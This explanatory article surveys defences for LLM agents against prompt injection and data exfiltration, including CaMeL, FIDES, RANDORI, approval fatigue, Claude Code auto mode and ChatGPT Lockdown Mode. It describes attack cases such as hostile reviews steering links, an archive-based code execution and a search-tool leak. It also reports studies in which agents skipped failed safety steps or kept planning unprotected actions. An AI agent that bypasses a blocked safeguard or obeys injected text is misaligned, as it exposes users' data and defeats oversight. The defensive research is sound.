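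### A planner that never reads the reviews

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, avoids some of this overblocking by using two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the division, which follows a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts information from it, but has no tools. For a question about the Metallica reviews, the program might be:

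```
reviews = get_reviews("metallica")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these reviews", reviews)
show(summary)
```

Only the quarantined model reads the hostile review. The review can make the summary false, but it can't add a line to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before the agent fetched the reviews.

An attacker can still influence the values in a correct program. Suppose the visitor asks the assistant to open the article that the reviewers recommend:

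```
link = ask_reader("Find the recommended article", reviews)
page = read_page(link)
```

Because the attacker now chooses the link, CaMeL also records the source and permitted readers of every value. A policy function checks these records each time the program calls a tool. If the policy for `read_page` requires a trusted address, the function rejects the call with the attacker's link.

CaMeL detects the problem only when the program reaches that line. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a diagram of all its possible steps, then uses a model checker to search every path for violations of rules such as "`read_page` never receives an address taken from a review". If it finds a violation, it sends a description of the path to the privileged model, which can write another plan. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it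 sometimes rejects a safe program. It leaves rules that depend on actual values to CaMeL's run-time checks.

Researchers have also adapted CaMeL to other kinds of agent. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner writes its program, including branches, before a quarantined model looks at the screen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) deals with several agents that work together.

### Hiding text behind variable names

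FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, lets the model plan one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and shows the model only a variable name, such as `#reviews_0`. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model summarise its contents. The model can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and FIDES restricts its later tool calls.

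Some tasks depend on what the untrusted text says. If the visitor wants the assistant to check the event page only when a review mentions a cancellation, the isolated model can answer with only "yes" or "no". A developer may accept such an answer even though it comes from untrusted text. The attacker can then make the assistant check the event page unnecessarily, but one bit is too little to carry an address or an instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their evaluation because few test tasks needed it.

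Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo, the collection of agent tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 injections succeeded. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its policy checks were off and none succeeded when they were on. These counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues thought the benchmark's automatic scoring had misjudged, including calls that the policy had blocked.

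*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) points out that AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so a low count of successful attacks alone doesn't show robustness. FIDES's labels don't depend on an attack's wording, which is a better reason to expect its result to hold.

### What the guarantees leave out

FIDES guarantees that private data doesn't flow directly to places outsiders can read. It doesn't prevent outsiders from learning something from which address the agent requests, a leak that also remains under an exact-URL rule. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because in practice it would forbid any call that outsiders can see once the agent had read something private.

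*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. First, CaMeL updated a variable's label only when the program changed the variable. If a program left a variable unchanged exactly when a secret bank balance exceeded some amount, the variable kept its "public" label even though its value revealed that the balance was above that amount. Second, CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a longer string, which is how programs commonly build URLs.

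Another gap was in CaMeL's retry loop, which is ordinary code that doesn't track labels. When a program fails, CaMeL tries again, and whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret. One blocked attempt reveals at most one bit, but nothing stops further attempts from revealing more.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language that carries labels through every step, and used a computer to check the proof that secrets cannot influence public results. The proof does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. It also depends on the developer labelling sources correctly, so a review stored as part of the official event description would be treated as trusted.

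The RANDORI agent practises on artificial data before it acts in the real world, so its retries reveal nothing. Its planner can also declare in advance that it will trust a particular value from an untrusted source, which security researchers call endorsement. Across 1,296 attacked runs with three models, two attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file that the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocked this attack but couldn't pay genuine bills from files.

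### The cost in completed tasks

The label checks also stop many tasks when nobody is attacking. In the table of AgentDojo results, the first two rows are averages across its four groups of tasks, and the two marked "banking" cover only the banking group.

| Agent | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | 84% | 42% | 0 |
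| FIDES, GPT-4o | 61% | 50% | 0 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2, banking | 67% | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| RANDORI, GPT-5.2, banking | Not applicable | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| *SPA* (2026) | 53% | 29% | 0 of 949 |

The CaMeL figures come from Garby and colleagues' own runs of CaMeL. They are uncertain because the banking group has only 16 tasks, each run three times. RANDORI with its checks on completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks off.

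Part of the loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other failures come from how the model handles variables, and a better model reduces them. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a reasoning model.

In the *SPA* tests, only four of the 949 attacks succeeded with the checks off. Turning the checks on stopped those four but reduced the share of tasks completed by 24 percentage points. Based on these attacks alone, a developer might not think the checks worthwhile, though a bank probably would, since all four successes were in banking.

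The choice of policy strongly affects how many tasks an agent completes. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent completed 33.2% of AgentDojo's tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under a policy based on where each piece of data came from. *APPA* (2026) offers the agent permitted ways to continue after a block, where other systems abandon the task. It reports completion rates between 64.2% and 91%, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. Its tests used different tasks, so its figures can't be compared with those in the table.

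### Asking a person to decide

The software can ask the user about a blocked task instead of abandoning it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that the fair comparison is with agents that already ask for approval before every consequential action. They counted the approvals each design needed on AgentDojo.

With o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals over all the tasks it completed. Adding label checks and requesting approval only for calls that failed them lowered the average to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. The ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without requesting any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA, Kolluri and colleagues' own agent.

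PRUDENTIA gives the planner the rules that apply to each tool, so the planner can avoid breaking them. It can also prompt the user to endorse a document once rather than approve each resulting action. An email listing ten tasks then needs one endorsement instead of ten approvals. But mistakenly endorsing a hostile document does more harm than mistakenly approving one action, because every instruction in the document becomes trusted.

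Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would notice and reject a malicious call. People who see many harmless prompts tend to stop reading them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) builds this fatigue into a simulation, with the following probability that a reviewer catches a bad call:

```
h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ
```

*L* is the average number of harmless calls per task that the reviewer must approve, and *k* counts earlier attempts and requests for approval. Under the assumed constants, a fresh reviewer catches 90% of bad calls. This falls to 63% with one harmless request per task, and to about 30% after ten earlier attempts. Although the constants are assumptions, the results show why an attacker might gain from flooding a reviewer with requests, and why a system that asks less often may be safer.

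### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In auto mode, a separate automatic classifier checks actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested.

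In a study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands, according to results quoted by Willison (2026). The testers' refusal rate was about half the 27% that the most tired reviewer in the simulation above catches on a first attempt.

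The testers didn't know what the study was about, which makes the result more realistic. But they may have had less to lose than developers working on their own files, and Anthropic commissioned the study of its own product. Even at 89%, auto mode would have allowed about one in nine dangerous commands.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from the company Trajectory Labs, which used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The figure is probably 720 attempts per model, not 720 shared among the three. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives 72 scenarios run ten times each for Opus 5 alone, and an equal three-way split would be 240 attempts per model, which doesn't divide evenly among 72 scenarios.

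The calculation used for TicketOracle then gives these upper limits for one model's true failure rate:

```
1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%    if all attempts are independent
1 − 0.05^(1/72)  ≈ 4.1%    if ten runs of a scenario count as one
```

The higher limit is safer to use because repeated runs of one scenario may not be independent. Both limits apply only to similar scenarios.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could recognise a malicious software package if a project's instructions present installing it as a normal step in running the tests. Earlier, in June, he described a public challenge to extract a secret by email from an assistant. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt contained rules against revealing secrets. About 6,000 attempts failed,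 but he still advised against relying on such an assistant where an injection could do irreversible damage.

Later in August, Johann Rehberger got Claude Code with Opus 5 to run a hostile program in auto mode. The agent unpacked an archive and then ran code that looked harmless but loaded a file from the archive. Crosley lists three successes in five runs for the main attack, and three in five and four in five for two versions of another attack. Rehberger acknowledges that these samples are too small to give a reliable success rate. In a few runs, Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the command.

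Willison later added a correction saying that the model had not obeyed instructions from a website, so this was not prompt injection in the usual sense. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, but it shows that an agent can do harm without an injected instruction. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their network traffic, monitoring them and denying them access to passwords and keys.

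### Removing one of three capabilities

Willison also prefers to limit what an agent could do if an attacker took it over. He calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data through injected text, so removing any one of them prevents the theft. On the ticket site, the choices would be:

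| Capability removed | Change to the assistant | What visitors lose |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | No access to orders, accounts or personal details given in the chat | Help with their own tickets |
| Untrusted content | No reviews, outside pages or uploaded files | Opinions and tour news |
| Outside communication | No `read_page`, and no outside images or link previews in replies | Tour news |

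Willison considers outside communication the easiest capability to remove from an agent, but it is easy to overlook a channel. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram showed that an agent in Notion, a notes and documents app, could leak a client list through its search tool, because the tool accepted URLs as well as search terms.

Removing one capability prevents theft but not damage. In TicketOracle, the attacker deleted a user without learning anything private.

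The developer can also divide the work between two agents. One reads reviews and tour news but has no access to information about the visitor, while the other handles orders and never receives text written by strangers. The division fails if the reading agent can pass free text to the other, because that text could contain an injected instruction. Passing only a score from one to five would be safer. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found, in an analysis that did not run a language model, that assigning sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce the number of tasks that label checks block.

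### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI announced a setting called Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's help page, which Willison quotes, the mode limits outbound network requests that could carry sensitive data to an attacker. By June, OpenAI was introducing it for personal accounts, including free ones, and for smaller business customers.

Injected text can still reach the model. OpenAI gives cached web pages and uploaded files as examples, and warns that an injection there could change ChatGPT's behaviour or make its answers less accurate.

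Willison approves of the design because it appears to use fixed rules rather than another model that an attacker could deceive. He concludes from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. The mode removes some functions, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, recommends it only for people whose position, work or data makes them more likely targets.

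### What an agent does after a block

When a call is blocked, the agent usually receives an error message and looks for another way to reach its goal. Claude Code's auto mode relies on this behavior. When it blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

The alternative an agent finds may be less safe, as when Gemini turned to a shell command in Antigravity. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents drop a protection when the tool that provides it fails. The tasks required a safety step before a sensitive one, such as scanning a file before uploading it. When the researchers made the safety step fail, the agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs that ended normally (16%). When the researchers caused failures at random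 instead, this happened in 9 of 247 runs (4%). No text told the agents to skip the safety step. In 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, the agent still completed its task, so a user who checked only the result would not have noticed that the protection was missing.

Telling an agent that a check has failed doesn't always stop it from planning unprotected actions. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues recorded 68 runs in which an agent kept planning them after receiving a genuine failure notice.

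They then moved the requirement out of the agent's plan and into software that checked every sensitive action just before it happened, whichever tool the agent used. The agents committed 97 violations in 288 runs without this software and none in 576 runs with it. In half of the protected runs, the software also helped the agent find a permitted alternative. When services failed, this help raised the share of tasks that one model completed safely by 22 percentage points.

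On the ticket site, the developer would send every tool's requests through the same check, including requests from tools added later, and give the agent no other way to reach the network.
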